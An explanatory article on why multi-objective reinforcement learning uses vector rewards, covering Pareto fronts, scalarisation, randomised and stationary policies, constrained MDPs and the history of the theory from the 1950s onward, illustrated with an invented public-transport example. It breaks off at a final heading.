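# Why multi-objective reinforcement learning departs from a single scalar reward

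## What changes when a reward is a vector instead of a number?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its actions. After each action it observes what happens and receives a score, the reward, and over many trials it comes to favour the actions that lead to high scores. Normally the reward is one number per step. In multi-objective reinforcement learning it is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each thing the designers care about. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a public transport system that should keep both commuters' travel time and pollution low.

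Using a vector reward is a small change to the model but a much larger change to what counts as a solution. The larger change is easiest to see by comparison with the single-number case, where the theory is unusually tidy.

### The case of a single number

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. For a transport operator, the state might be the condition of the roads this morning, and the actions might be the timetables it could run.

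A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1, and a reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Some papers, including several older ones, instead stop the process after a fixed number of steps and add the rewards without discounting. The return varies by chance from run to run, so the value function Vπ(s) is defined as the expected return of policy π from state s.

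The scalar case is easy because an optimal policy can be simple. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning* that, for a discounted MDP with finitely many actions, some policy achieves the highest possible value from every starting state at once by picking one action based only on the present state. No policy that remembers the whole past or chooses actions at random can do better.

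When the reward is a single number, remembering the past doesn't help an agent choose better actions. Rewards add up, so later choices cannot change what the agent has already collected. By the Markov property, the possible futures from a state don't depend on how the agent reached it, so neither does the best continuation. Choosing actions at random doesn't help either, because the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the actions it might pick, which cannot exceed the value of the best one.

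The Bellman equation turns this into a method. It defines the best achievable value V⋆ in terms of itself:

V⋆(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′)), summing over next states s′

In the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the operator can run a full or a reduced timetable. On a clear day, the reduced timetable earns 10, but commuters drive instead and the roads are jammed the next day. The full timetable earns 8 and keeps the roads clear. A jammed day earns 2 whatever the operator does, and the roads clear overnight. With γ = 0.9, the solution is V⋆(clear) = 80 and V⋆(jammed) = 74. On a clear day, the full timetable is worth 8 + 0.9 × 80 = 80 and the reduced one 10 + 0.9 × 74 = 76.6, so the operator should run the full timetable even though it earns less that day. If the values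 are unknown, one can start from any guess and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation until the estimates converge on the solution.

All of this leans on the "max". Given two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

### Three policies and no winner

A multi-objective MDP (called a "vector-valued MDP" in older papers) differs from an ordinary MDP only in its reward function, which returns a vector with one component per objective. Discounting and adding work component by component, so a policy's value is a vector of its expected returns on each objective. Some formulations minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only flips the signs.

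Suppose the transport operator has three policies to choose from, and measures each against today's service in suitable units. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Travel time saved | Pollution avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Express | 8 | 3 |
| Green | 4 | 7 |
| Diesel | 6 | 2 |

Express saves more time and avoids more pollution than Diesel, so nobody who wants more of each would choose Diesel. One value vector Pareto-dominates another, as Express's does Diesel's, if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Neither Express nor Green dominates the other, because Express saves more time and Green avoids more pollution. The operator therefore cannot say which policy is best, even knowing the expected outcome of each exactly.

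Vector rewards give policies a partial ordering, in which some pairs can't be ranked. Roijers and colleagues point out that the ordering across all states is already partial with scalar rewards, because one policy may be better than another from one starting state and worse from a second. But with scalar rewards, any two policies can still be compared from a given state, and at least one policy is the best from every state. With vector rewards, it may be impossible to rank two policies even from a single state.

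The Pareto front is the set of policies, or of their value vectors, that no available policy dominates. Here it contains Express and Green. Early papers call such policies "efficient". *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) defines the efficient part of any set of vectors as those members that no other member equals or exceeds in every component. With only one objective, the efficient part is the maximum, so the ordinary "max" is a special case. It is therefore tempting to replace the single values in the Bellman equation with sets of efficient vectors, as D. J. White did in 1982.

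Being on the front is a weak recommendation. A fourth policy with the vector (0, 7.1) would also be on it because no other policy avoids as much pollution, even though it saves no travel time and avoids only slightly more pollution than Green. Keeping only the policies on the front removes the plainly wasteful options, but it doesn't settle how to trade travel time against pollution.

### Getting back to a number

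To choose between Express and Green, someone has to say how much each objective matters. A scalarisation is a rule that turns a vector into one number. The simplest is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a weight of 0.7 on travel time and 0.3 on pollution, Express scores 6.5, Green 4.9 and Diesel 4.8. With the weights swapped, Green scores 6.1, Express 4.5 and Diesel 3.2. With equal weights, Express and Green tie.

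An operator could instead judge each policy by its weaker component, which gives Express 3, Green 4 and Diesel 2, and so pick Green. A utility function is any function, linear or not, that measures how much a user values each vector of outcomes. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, treat "utility function" and "scalarisation function" as synonyms. The terms still differ usefully in emphasis, because a utility function is meant to represent what somebody wants, while a scalarisation may be just an engineer's way to get an algorithm to run.

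Diesel loses under every rule above because another option dominates it. A utility function is strictly increasing if it goes up whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, so any such function gives a dominating vector a higher score than the one it dominates. This is why the Pareto front matters. A user may not know their own utility function, but if it is strictly increasing, the policy they want is on the front.

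The argument assumes that the user applies the function to the value vector, that is, to average outcomes. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that the user can also apply the function to the outcome of each run, or to the reward at each step, and then average or add the results. All of these lead to the same best policy if the function is a weighted sum, but they may not for other utility functions.

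An operator who knows the weights can use them to scalarise the reward before learning starts, which gives an ordinary MDP. If the city council disagrees about the weights, the operator may prefer to learn a coverage set and choose a policy from it later. A coverage set is a collection of policies that contains a best one for every utility function under consideration.

### Kinds of policy

When the reward is a vector, it matters a great deal which kinds of policy we allow. Policies differ in how much information they use, and with a scalar reward the simplest kind is good enough.

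| Kind of policy | What the choice may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | The present state | Run the full timetable whenever the roads are clear |
| Markov | The present state and the time | On clear roads, run the full timetable on even-numbered days only |
| History-dependent | Also earlier states, actions or rewards | Switch to cleaner buses once total pollution passes some level |

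Each kind includes the one above it. For example, a stationary policy is a Markov policy whose choices don't depend on the time step. A policy of any kind can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given situation, or randomised, choosing among actions by chance. Many papers write "stochastic" for "randomised".

Papers define histories and non-stationary policies differently, which can matter when comparing their theorems. Agarwal and colleagues include past rewards in a history, whereas Mifrani includes only past states. Hayes and colleagues call a policy "non-stationary" if it depends on anything beyond the current state, including the sum of rewards so far. Whether a policy is stationary also depends on how the state is defined. If the state includes the running total of pollution, the last policy in the table becomes stationary, but the set of states becomes much larger.

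An example in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing at random can create a compromise that no deterministic policy offers. The agent starts in a middle state and makes one choice that matters, left or right. Going left incurs a cost on the first objective at every later step and none on the second, and going right does the reverse. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two deterministic options have expected costs of (9, 0) and (0, 9). An agent that tosses a fair coin has an expected cost of (4.5, 4.5), which neither deterministic option dominates. With a single cost, tossing a coin would have no benefit, because its expected cost could not be lower than that of the better option.

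The transport operator can also toss a coin at the outset to choose between Express and Green. This gives the value vector (6, 5), which matches Diesel on travel time and beats it on pollution. Varying the odds gives every point on the line between Express and Green. A similar result holds for the long-run average cost per step. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the achievable vectors form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces) and the Pareto front is a continuous surface on its boundary.

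These compromises exist only on average. In the left-or-right example, every run still puts the whole penalty on one objective. That is unacceptable in some applications, which therefore need deterministic policies. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor should flip a coin over a patient's treatment, and Hayes and colleagues rule out a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and flooding the town below, however good its other outcomes.

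Feinstein and colleagues cite a 2006 theorem that Markov policies attain every Pareto-optimal vector that history-dependent policies attain. They apply it to randomised policies and expected discounted costs, where an agent that knows the time and the present state gains nothing on the Pareto front by remembering more. Among deterministic policies, however, White showed that one that varies its actions over time can dominate one that does not.

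### A constraint is not an objective

Instead of using weights, the operator might aim to save as much travel time as possible, provided that pollution avoided is at least 5. This is a constrained MDP, which also has several reward signals but poses a different problem. The difference, according to Roijers and colleagues, is that any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below any policy that meets them all, however well it does on everything else.

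In the example, Express fails the limit because it avoids only 3 units of pollution, and it would still fail if it saved 800 units of travel time instead of 8. Under a weighted sum with any positive weight on travel time, a large enough saving would make Express win. Once a policy meets the limit, avoiding more pollution does not improve its ranking. A new policy, Hybrid, with the vector (5, 5), beats Green under the constraint because it saves more time, even though Green avoids two more units of pollution. Under the weights that favoured Green earlier, Green still wins by 6.1 to 5.

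The kind of policy allowed also matters here. If the limit applies to the expected total, the coin toss between Express and Green meets it exactly and saves 6 units of time, more than either Green or Hybrid. Roijers and colleagues report a general result that Feinberg and Shwartz published in 1995. With one objective to maximise and M constraints, a policy needs at most M random actions, all within some finite opening period, after which it can be deterministic and stationary. The operator has one constraint, so one toss is enough. But an operator who needs the limit to hold in every run cannot use the toss, because half the time it selects Express, whose expected pollution saving is below the limit.

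## Why not add the objectives up before learning starts?

Often the operator should add the objectives up. If the operator knows that a unit of travel time is worth exactly two units of pollution, and expects that to stay true, they can compute one number per step and run any standard algorithm. Roijers and colleagues accept this, but argue for keeping the rewards as a vector when converting them to a single number fails or is impractical.

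Converting several objectives into one reward before learning takes two steps. Someone must specify the scalarisation, then find a single reward whose expected sum over time under every policy equals that policy's scalarised value. Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which one of these steps is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. These obstacles are practical, so they would matter even if a suitable scalar reward always existed in principle.

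### When the weights arrive late

Suppose economists can put a price on the working time that commuters lose, and the operator pays for its pollution by buying credits on an open market. Both objectives can then be measured in money, so a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. But the price of credits keeps changing, and if the transport system is complex, the operator may not have time to compute a new plan every day.

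Roijers and colleagues suggest computing a coverage set for all possible prices in advance. This takes more work than solving the problem for one price, but the operator does it only once and can do so when spare computing power is available. After that, the operator only has to look up the day's price and pick the matching policy.

In the invented example from earlier, let a unit of travel time saved be worth 1 and a unit of pollution avoided be worth p. Express is worth 8 + 3p and Green 4 + 7p, so Express is better when p is below 1 and Green is better when p is above 1. The policy with the vector (0, 7.1) overtakes Green only when p passes 40. If the operator is sure that p will stay below 40, it needs to keep only Express and Green.

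A mining company is in the same position if its policies yield different amounts of several minerals whose prices change daily. Hayes and colleagues give the less tidy example of a wind farm whose operator wants high output and low maintenance costs. Running the turbines harder wears them out, but storms, wakes from neighbouring turbines and an unstable grid also affect how long the parts last, in ways engineers don't understand well. With no market price to look up, the operator keeps several policies ready so that it can respond quickly as it learns more.

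### When nobody can state the weights

In other cases, no one ever settles on the weights. Economists may be unable to say what commuters' lost time costs. Roijers and colleagues also imagine a new train line that would make the transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the designer cannot say how much the view's beauty is worth. If a committee or legislature makes the decision, its members may want different things and have no agreed weights. The algorithm then returns a set of policies, and people choose from it on whatever grounds they like.

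One could put a price on a lost view by estimating how much less the affected houses would sell for. Roijers and colleagues concede that this is possible in principle, but argue that it forces people to express their preferences in an unnatural way. Setting weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They take this point from decision analysis, where the standard practice is to present the alternatives first and ask about preferences afterwards.

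In the transport example, adding the objectives up before learning means the council has to say how much pollution it would accept for a unit of travel time without knowing what levels of either are achievable, and its answer may well depend on those levels. After learning, it can compare Express with Green and ask whether 4 more units of travel time are worth 4 units of pollution. It doesn't need an opinion about exchange rates that no available policy offers.

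Weights are also a poor way to control an agent. Hayes and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants to double a power plant's average output can't simply double the reward for power, because outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. In the transport example, suppose the two weights add up to 1. Lowering the weight on travel time from 0.9 to 0.6 changes nothing because Express is still best, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 makes Green the best policy and halves the travel time saved. A council that asks for "a bit more weight on pollution" therefore can't tell in advance whether the policy will change.

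Engineers often set the weights by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues describe how this might work for a water reservoir with a power plant. The engineers set a large penalty for floods, a reward for power and a smaller penalty for each step on which farmers get too little water. They train the agent, look at what it does, change the numbers and train it again until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process "semi-blind". The engineers see only the policies that their guesses produce, so the one they accept may be far from the best available. When they set the flood penalty, they are also deciding how much flood risk the people downstream should bear, a decision that belongs to someone else.

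As evidence, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, in which the agent controls a piston and should engage the clutch quickly and smoothly. In 2012, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. A year later, Brys and colleagues tried several utility functions with different settings and found some better policies, though Hayes and colleagues don't say how much better. The later study also searched more widely, so some of the gain may have come from the extra searching, which an engineer could also have done with a scalar reward.

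That engineer could train one agent for each of many weights and show the council all the results. This would address most of the complaints about trial and error, but it is already a simple multi-objective method, because people see the alternatives before they choose, even though each agent learns from a single number.

### When the scores do not add up over time

Sometimes the operator knows exactly what it wants, but a weighted sum can't express it. Suppose the council judges the service over two days by whichever objective has the lower total. A plan that yields (3, 0) on one day and (0, 3) on the next totals (3, 3), so it scores 3, but each day scored separately gets 0. An agent rewarded with the daily scores would prefer two days of (1, 1), which the council would score only 2.

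Standard algorithms need additive rewards. The usual fix is to add the running totals to the state, but Roijers and colleagues warn that the extra states can make the problem intractable. The earlier timetable problem had two states, but it has 20,000 if the operator tracks two running totals that can each take 100 values. A method designed for vector rewards may then take less work than the conversion. It returns only one policy here because the operator's preferences are already settled.

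Keeping the objectives in a vector can occasionally help even when the operator knows the weights for summing them. In large problems the agent has to approximate its values instead of storing one for every state, and Roijers and colleagues note that the separate values may be easier to estimate than their weighted sum.

### Explaining a choice and changing one's mind

Hayes and colleagues give two further reasons that apply once the agent is in use. One is that separate objectives help the agent explain its choices. Suppose a household robot knocks over a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot learned from a single reward, it could report only something like a loss of 3.451 in value for swerving, which would mean very little to the owner. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family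 dog by 0.5%.

The fuller answer also helps the owner find any mistake. If the robot overestimated the chance of hitting the dog, its value estimate for that objective is wrong. If the estimate is right but the owner thinks such a small risk of bumping a dog is worth taking to save the vase, the utility function is wrong. The two faults need different repairs, and the owner couldn't tell them apart from a single number. To give the fuller answer, the robot needs only a vector of values for the actions it compares, not a whole set of policies.

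The other reason is that people change their minds. An agent trained on one weighted sum needs more training when the weights change, whereas an operator with a coverage set can switch to another policy in the set. For example, someone who usually travels cheaply may care more about reliability on the day of an important meeting. Hayes and colleagues say that a planner with several policies ready could adjust that one trip, while a conventional planner would have to start from scratch.

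Switching policies is not always free, however. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a submarine may take more than ten years to build and no government can expect today's plan to still be the best one in fifteen years. Cancelling one production line and starting another costs money and may leave the forces unbalanced in the meantime. Computing a set of policies in advance doesn't solve this unless the computation also accounts for the expense and disruption of switching between them.

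### Evidence from practice

It is harder to show how much this has mattered outside research papers. In the documentation for *multiobjectiveMDP*, a collection of algorithms for the programming language R, Mifrani (2026) reports that a survey commissioned by the journal *Interfaces* found the "multi-objective nature of problems" to be one of the chief obstacles to applying MDPs successfully in the real world.

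The survey, which Mifrani doesn't name, is probably *Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes*, which D. J. White published in *Interfaces* in 1985, three years after his paper on vector rewards. The link is not certain because the survey's abstract does not mention multiple objectives. White looked for applications whose results had been implemented or had influenced a decision. He found few that had been implemented, although more and more people seemed to be modelling problems as MDPs. His 1988 extension, *Further Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes*, also covers analyses based on real data.

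Even if Mifrani's account is entirely accurate, it would show only that practitioners faced several objectives and found this a problem, not that vector rewards would have solved it. Published applications may also have been scarce for other reasons. Howard (2002) recalls that policy iteration, now a standard method for solving MDPs, grew out of work connected with the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. Because the work was proprietary, he had to present the method with artificial examples.

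Fairley, Shone and colleagues (2025), in *A Bi-Objective MDP Design approach to redundancy allocation with dynamic maintenance*, study systems with spare components, where the aims are high reliability and low running costs. The planner first decides how many components of each type to install, then which ones to repair as they fail. With three components installed, it may be sensible to leave the first failure alone because two still work. Once only one works, another failure would stop the system, so repair looks more attractive. How long to wait depends on how much reliability is worth, and a manager may prefer to decide that after seeing a set of policies to choose from.

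Fairley and colleagues compared a fast approximate method for finding the Pareto front with an exact one. The fast method was orders of magnitude quicker, and it missed a Pareto-optimal solution in only 2 of 42 cases. They also found that deciding on repairs as failures occur gave managers more options on the front and could produce some solutions that were both cheaper and more reliable than those without such decisions.

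These results show that a useful menu can be practical to compute, but not that it beats a well-chosen scalar reward, because neither comparison includes one. The flexible repairs produce the improvement on both objectives, and a planner with a single weighted objective could use them too. The study also concerns planning with known failure and repair rates rather than learning by trial and error.

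### What the extra policies cost

The most obvious drawback of keeping the objectives separate is the extra computation. Ordinary value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, keeps one number for each state. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) describes White's version for vector rewards, which keeps a set of vectors for each state. To update a state, White's algorithm lists, for each action, the states that action might lead to, and forms every combination of one vector from each of those states' sets.

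The number of combinations can grow quickly. Suppose every state has two actions and each action can lead to two states. If the algorithm starts with one vector per state, it has at most 2 candidates per state after one round, 8 after two, 128 after three and 32,768 after four. It discards dominated vectors along the way, which may shrink the sets a lot or hardly at all. Limiting the precision of the vectors is one way to keep fewer of them, but the algorithm then finds only an approximate front.

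For problems with a fixed number of steps, Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, instead describe a policy by the probability that the agent will be in each state and take each action at each time. The possible lists of probabilities form a polyhedron, and the deterministic policies correspond to its corners. Their algorithm can then search the corners for efficient policies using standard tools from linear programming. But they call listing all the efficient deterministic policies "onerous", and they expect an exhaustive search to be possible only for problems of moderate size.

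The resulting set can also be too large for people to use. If the agent may choose at random, the Pareto front often contains infinitely many policies, as with the coin toss between Express and Green. More objectives make the choice harder, and Hayes and colleagues cite a study that lists about seventeen for buying a single tank. They therefore advise against computing the whole front by default. Designers should first collect what they know about the user's preferences and decide which kinds of policy are acceptable, because each restriction can shrink the set. In the transport example, the set shrank once we knew that the price of pollution would stay below 40. If the utility function is a weighted sum and there are finitely many deterministic policies, a finite coverage set always exists, even when the agent may also choose at random.

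Finally, someone still has to choose a policy from the set. If the set is small, the user can look at every value vector in it. For larger sets, Hayes and colleagues point to a 2018 method by Zintgraf and colleagues, in which the user answers questions comparing options and a statistical model of the utility function is fitted to the answers. This brings back some of the questioning that the multi-objective approach was meant to avoid, although the user now compares options instead of supplying weights. It also assumes a single user with one set of preferences. A committee that couldn't agree on weights may not agree on a policy either, and a list of efficient policies doesn't include a rule for resolving the disagreement.

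## How were several objectives handled in decision processes before reinforcement learning?

Vector rewards are older than reinforcement learning. Mathematicians studied them from the 1950s, first in game theory and then in operations research. Most of this work assumed that the planner already knew the transition probabilities and rewards, so the problem was to compute good policies, not to learn them from experience. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, Mifrani's tutorial for the R package, dates strong interest in MDPs with several rewards to the 1980s, but most of the main methods had appeared by the end of 1980.

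### Games with vector payoffs

By the minimax theorem, every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has a value v. If both players choose moves at random with the right odds, the first can win at least v on average, and the second can keep the first from winning more than that on average. With vector payoffs there is generally no such v, because some outcomes can't be ranked. David Blackwell found a substitute in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Corley's *Games with Vector Payoffs* describes it as an asymptotic version of the theorem, which applies to games repeated many times.

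Repeating a decision lets a player use past results to balance two objectives. Suppose that in each round of a game, Ann asks for either apples or oranges, and her opponent decides whether to give her one or two. Ann wants her average numbers of apples and oranges to be equal. If she tosses a fair coin each round, the opponent can give two apples but only one orange, so she averages 1 apple and 0.5 oranges. Changing the odds doesn't help, because the opponent can keep the averages unequal whatever odds she chooses. But if she asks for whichever fruit she has less of, her totals never differ by more than 2. After 1,000 rounds, her averages differ by at most 0.002, whatever the opponent does. This strategy requires her to remember what she has received.

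The blog *Que-sais je?* (2017) gives calibrated forecasting as an application. If a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them, and likewise for every other percentage. Each percentage has its own error, so the errors form a vector, and the forecaster tries to bring its long-run average close to zero. With the blog's version of the strategy, the average approaches its target at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds with high probability, which Blackwell's original strategy does not achieve.

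Blackwell's games have no states, so a move doesn't change which options are available later. In an MDP, a move does affect later options, so a planner needs some way to work backwards from later consequences.

### Working backwards without a single scale

Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes the Bellman equation, relies on the principle of optimality: whatever the first action of an optimal plan, the rest of the plan must be optimal from the state that follows. In *Dynamic Programming in Multiplicative Lattices*, Brown and Strauch (1964) proved this principle, and the existence of optimal policies, for a class of problems whose outcomes are only partially ordered. The RAND Corporation issued the paper as a memorandum, and a journal version followed in 1965.

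In a lattice, any two elements have a least upper bound, the smallest element that is at least as high as both. For the value vectors of Express, (8, 3), and Green, (4, 7), it is (8, 7). A multiplicative lattice also has an operation for combining elements, which must be compatible with these bounds. For ordinary rewards the operation is addition, which is compatible because adding 5 to the larger of two numbers gives the same result as adding 5 to both and taking the larger sum. The Bellman equation relies on this when it adds today's reward to the best value of tomorrow's state. Brown and Strauch's result therefore showed that the backward calculation doesn't require outcomes to be single numbers. But no policy in the transport example achieves (8, 7), so the upper bound doesn't tell the operator which timetable to run.

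Daellenbach and De Kluyver (1980) worked on a more practical problem, choosing routes by several criteria. Suppose a traveller can reach the same junction in 30 minutes for €4 or in 35 minutes for €5. Any onward route adds the same time and cost to both, so the planner can discard the second option. The planner has to keep a third option that takes 40 minutes but costs €2. According to Roijers and colleagues, Daellenbach and De Kluyver's algorithm repeats these comparisons as many times as the longest route has steps, and finds every undominated route.

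They also gave two rules for choosing among the results. Both measure how far an option falls short of the best available value on each objective, as a fraction of that value, and multiply each shortfall by a weight. The "minsum" rule picks the option with the smallest total shortfall, and the "minmax" rule picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, they disagree about Express, Green and the earlier Hybrid policy, whose vector is (5, 5):

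| Policy | Shortfall on time | Shortfall on pollution | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Green | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hybrid | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

Green is best under minsum, and Hybrid is best under minmax. The planner still has to decide whether a large failure on one objective is worse than moderate failures on both.

Planning a route is easier because the traveller knows where each road leads. When actions have uncertain results, the planner has to combine vectors from several possible next states, a problem D. J. White addressed in 1982.

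### Linear programs and cones

Another approach avoids working backwards. A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and Viswanathan, Aggarwal and Nair (1977) used linear programming for multi-objective MDPs that eventually end. The method suits MDPs because a planner can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, as Mifrani and Noll do. Hernandez-Lerma and Romera (2000), in *Pareto Optimality in Multiobjective Markov Control Processes*, use a discounted version of these frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, it is

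x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at time t), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The frequencies have to satisfy one equation for each state j, where α(j) is the probability of starting there:

Σ x(j, a) = (1 − γ)α(j) + γ Σ P(j | s, a) · x(s, a), summing over actions on the left and over states and actions on the right

Under the equation, the process can be in state j only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. A policy's expected return on an objective is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, divided by 1 − γ. Every objective is therefore a linear function of the same frequencies, and adding an objective adds no variables or constraints. The possible frequencies form a convex set, so the value vectors do too, which is why tossing a coin between Express and Green can reach every point on the line between them.

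Novak (1989) wrote several kinds of infinite-horizon problem, with and without discounting, as linear programs with several objectives. Mifrani and Noll (2025) say that nobody had done this for problems with a fixed number of steps before their paper. Their claim doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1977 work, because a process that eventually ends does not have to end at a fixed time.

Furukawa (1980) instead redefined "better" using a convex cone K, a set of vectors that contains every sum of its members and every positive multiple of them. K specifies which changes count as improvements, so a vector x is at least as good as y if x − y lies in K. Pareto dominance is the special case in which K contains exactly the vectors with no negative component.

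A larger cone can represent partial agreement about trade-offs. Suppose the council agrees only that a unit of pollution avoided is worth between 0.5 and 0.9 units of travel time. Let K contain every change that causes no loss at any price in that range. Moving from Green to Express changes the outcome by (4, −4), which is worth 2 units of travel time at the lower price and 0.4 at the higher one. The council can therefore prefer Express without agreeing on a price, although neither policy Pareto-dominates the other. Cones like this one are "pointed", meaning that a change and its reverse can't both be improvements.

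Hernandez-Lerma and Romera classify Furukawa's method as a version of policy iteration. In ordinary policy iteration, the planner computes the value of a policy, looks for states where another action would do better, switches to those actions and repeats. In Furukawa's version, a switch must improve the value vector in the sense defined by the cone K. The planner may then run out of improvements while many incomparable alternatives remain.

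### Treating unknown weights as a hidden state

In the same year, C. C. White III and Kim handled unknown weights with methods for a different problem. D. J. White, who wrote the 1982 paper, is a different person, though both Whites wrote about MDPs with several criteria at almost the same time. Hernandez-Lerma and Romera list Kim as "Kwang" in their references.

White and Kim's method translates a multi-objective MDP into a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent instead keeps a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Roijers and colleagues explain the translation by imagining that only one of the objectives is the true one and that the agent doesn't know which. The state then consists of the ordinary state, which the agent sees, and the identity of the true objective, which it never observes.

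Suppose the transport operator thinks there is a 0.7 probability that travel time is the true objective and a 0.3 probability that pollution is. The expected score of Express is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, the same as its weighted sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Nothing the operator observes gives any information about the true objective, so these probabilities never change and act as fixed weights.

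Solving the new problem for every belief therefore solves the original one for every set of weights. If w is the belief that travel time is the true objective, Express scores 3 + 5w and Green scores 7 − 3w. The best score at each w is the higher of these two lines, which cross at w = 0.5.

White and Kim showed that the two problems have exactly the same solutions when the number of steps is finite. Over an infinite horizon the translation is less attractive, because no algorithm can solve every partially observable MDP exactly, though a planner can approximate by solving for a long but finite period. Roijers and colleagues point out that the translation makes the problem look harder than it is, since a planner can compute an exact coverage set for weighted sums directly. General methods for partially observable problems also waste effort allowing for observations that might reveal the hidden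 part of the state, when none do here. Some can't be used at all, because they plan for one starting belief and so cover only one set of weights.

### When is a stationary policy good enough?

Stationary policies are easy to store and carry out, so planners want to know when they can consider only these. Henig studied this question in *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming* (1983), and Wakuta studied it in *Optimal stationary policies in the vector-valued Markov decision process* (1992) and *Vector-valued Markov decision processes and the systems of linear inequalities* (1995). The answers can look contradictory because authors compared different kinds of policy.

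| Work | Policies it compares |
|---|---|
| C. C. White III and Kim (1980) | Deterministic policies, which may change over time |
| D. J. White (1982) | Deterministic Markov policies |
| Furukawa (1980), Henig (1983) | A restricted class; some papers of this type use only deterministic stationary policies |
| Wakuta (1992, 1995) | Stationary policies against all policies, including randomised and history-dependent ones |
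| Hernandez-Lerma and Romera (2000) | All policies |

The entry for Furukawa and Henig is vague because it rests on Hernandez-Lerma and Romera's remark about a group of papers that use cones.

Henig proved that in an MDP the Pareto-optimal policies include a stationary one. The value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies lie in the convex hull of the stationary policies' vectors, which is the set of those vectors and all their weighted averages. This is compatible with D. J. White's result that a deterministic policy that changes over time can dominate a stationary one, because Henig's theorem doesn't imply that every stationary policy is Pareto-optimal, or that a single deterministic stationary policy can reach every point in the hull. An operator can reach the weighted averages by choosing at random between stationary policies, but if that isn't allowed, the operator may have to vary the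 timetable over time instead.

In the transport example, whether Hybrid counts as efficient depends on whether the comparison includes coin tosses between policies. None of the deterministic policies Express, Green and Hybrid dominates another. But a fair coin toss between Express and Green gives (6, 5), which dominates Hybrid's (5, 5).

Wakuta set a harder test, in which no randomised or history-dependent policy may dominate the stationary policy. The 1992 paper uses scalarisation to give a necessary condition for passing this test and a different sufficient condition. In scalarisation, the two usually differ because some weights can be zero. For example, if the operator gives travel time no weight, a policy with the vector (3, 7) ties with Green for the best score, even though Green dominates it. Strictly positive weights prevent this.

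The 1995 paper describes the optimal stationary policies by systems of linear inequalities and gives an algorithm for finding all of them. The algorithm improves policies and checks each candidate by solving its system. For a simplified check of Hybrid, let w be the weight on travel time and 1 − w the weight on pollution. Hybrid scores 5 at every weight. It matches or beats Express only if 5 ≥ 3 + 5w, so w can be at most 0.4, and it matches or beats Green only if 5 ≥ 7 − 3w, so w must be at least 0.67. Wakuta solves such systems by Fourier elimination, which removes a variable by pairing each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Here that leaves 0.67 ≤ 0.4, which is false, so Hybrid fails the check because no weight makes it the best choice.

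The algorithm is still in use. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP* runs it on a randomly generated problem with two states, two objectives and a discount factor of 0.7. Of the six deterministic stationary policies, the algorithm finds three that are efficient from both starting states. From the first state, their value vectors are roughly (0.56, 5.77), (3.33, 1.44) and (3.35, 0.56). The third policy gains only 0.02 over the second on the first objective and loses 0.88 on the second objective. It is the best of the three only if a unit of the second objective is worth less than about 0.022 units of the first. So even the stricter test can leave policies that few people would choose.

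*A note on the structure of value spaces* (Wakuta, 1999) addresses how to build compromises between deterministic stationary policies. If the value vectors of several such policies span a flat face of the set of achievable values, some randomisation of those policies reaches any point on that face. Roijers and colleagues note that Wakuta's policies randomise while they run, whereas a planner can also pick one policy at random at the start. A transport operator who picks once at the start commits the whole run to Express or Green, while one who picks at random every morning can give each objective a share of the days in the same run.

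All of this assumes that the objectives share one discount factor. When they don't, even their sum may have no nearly optimal stationary policy, as Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) showed in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*.

### From planning to learning

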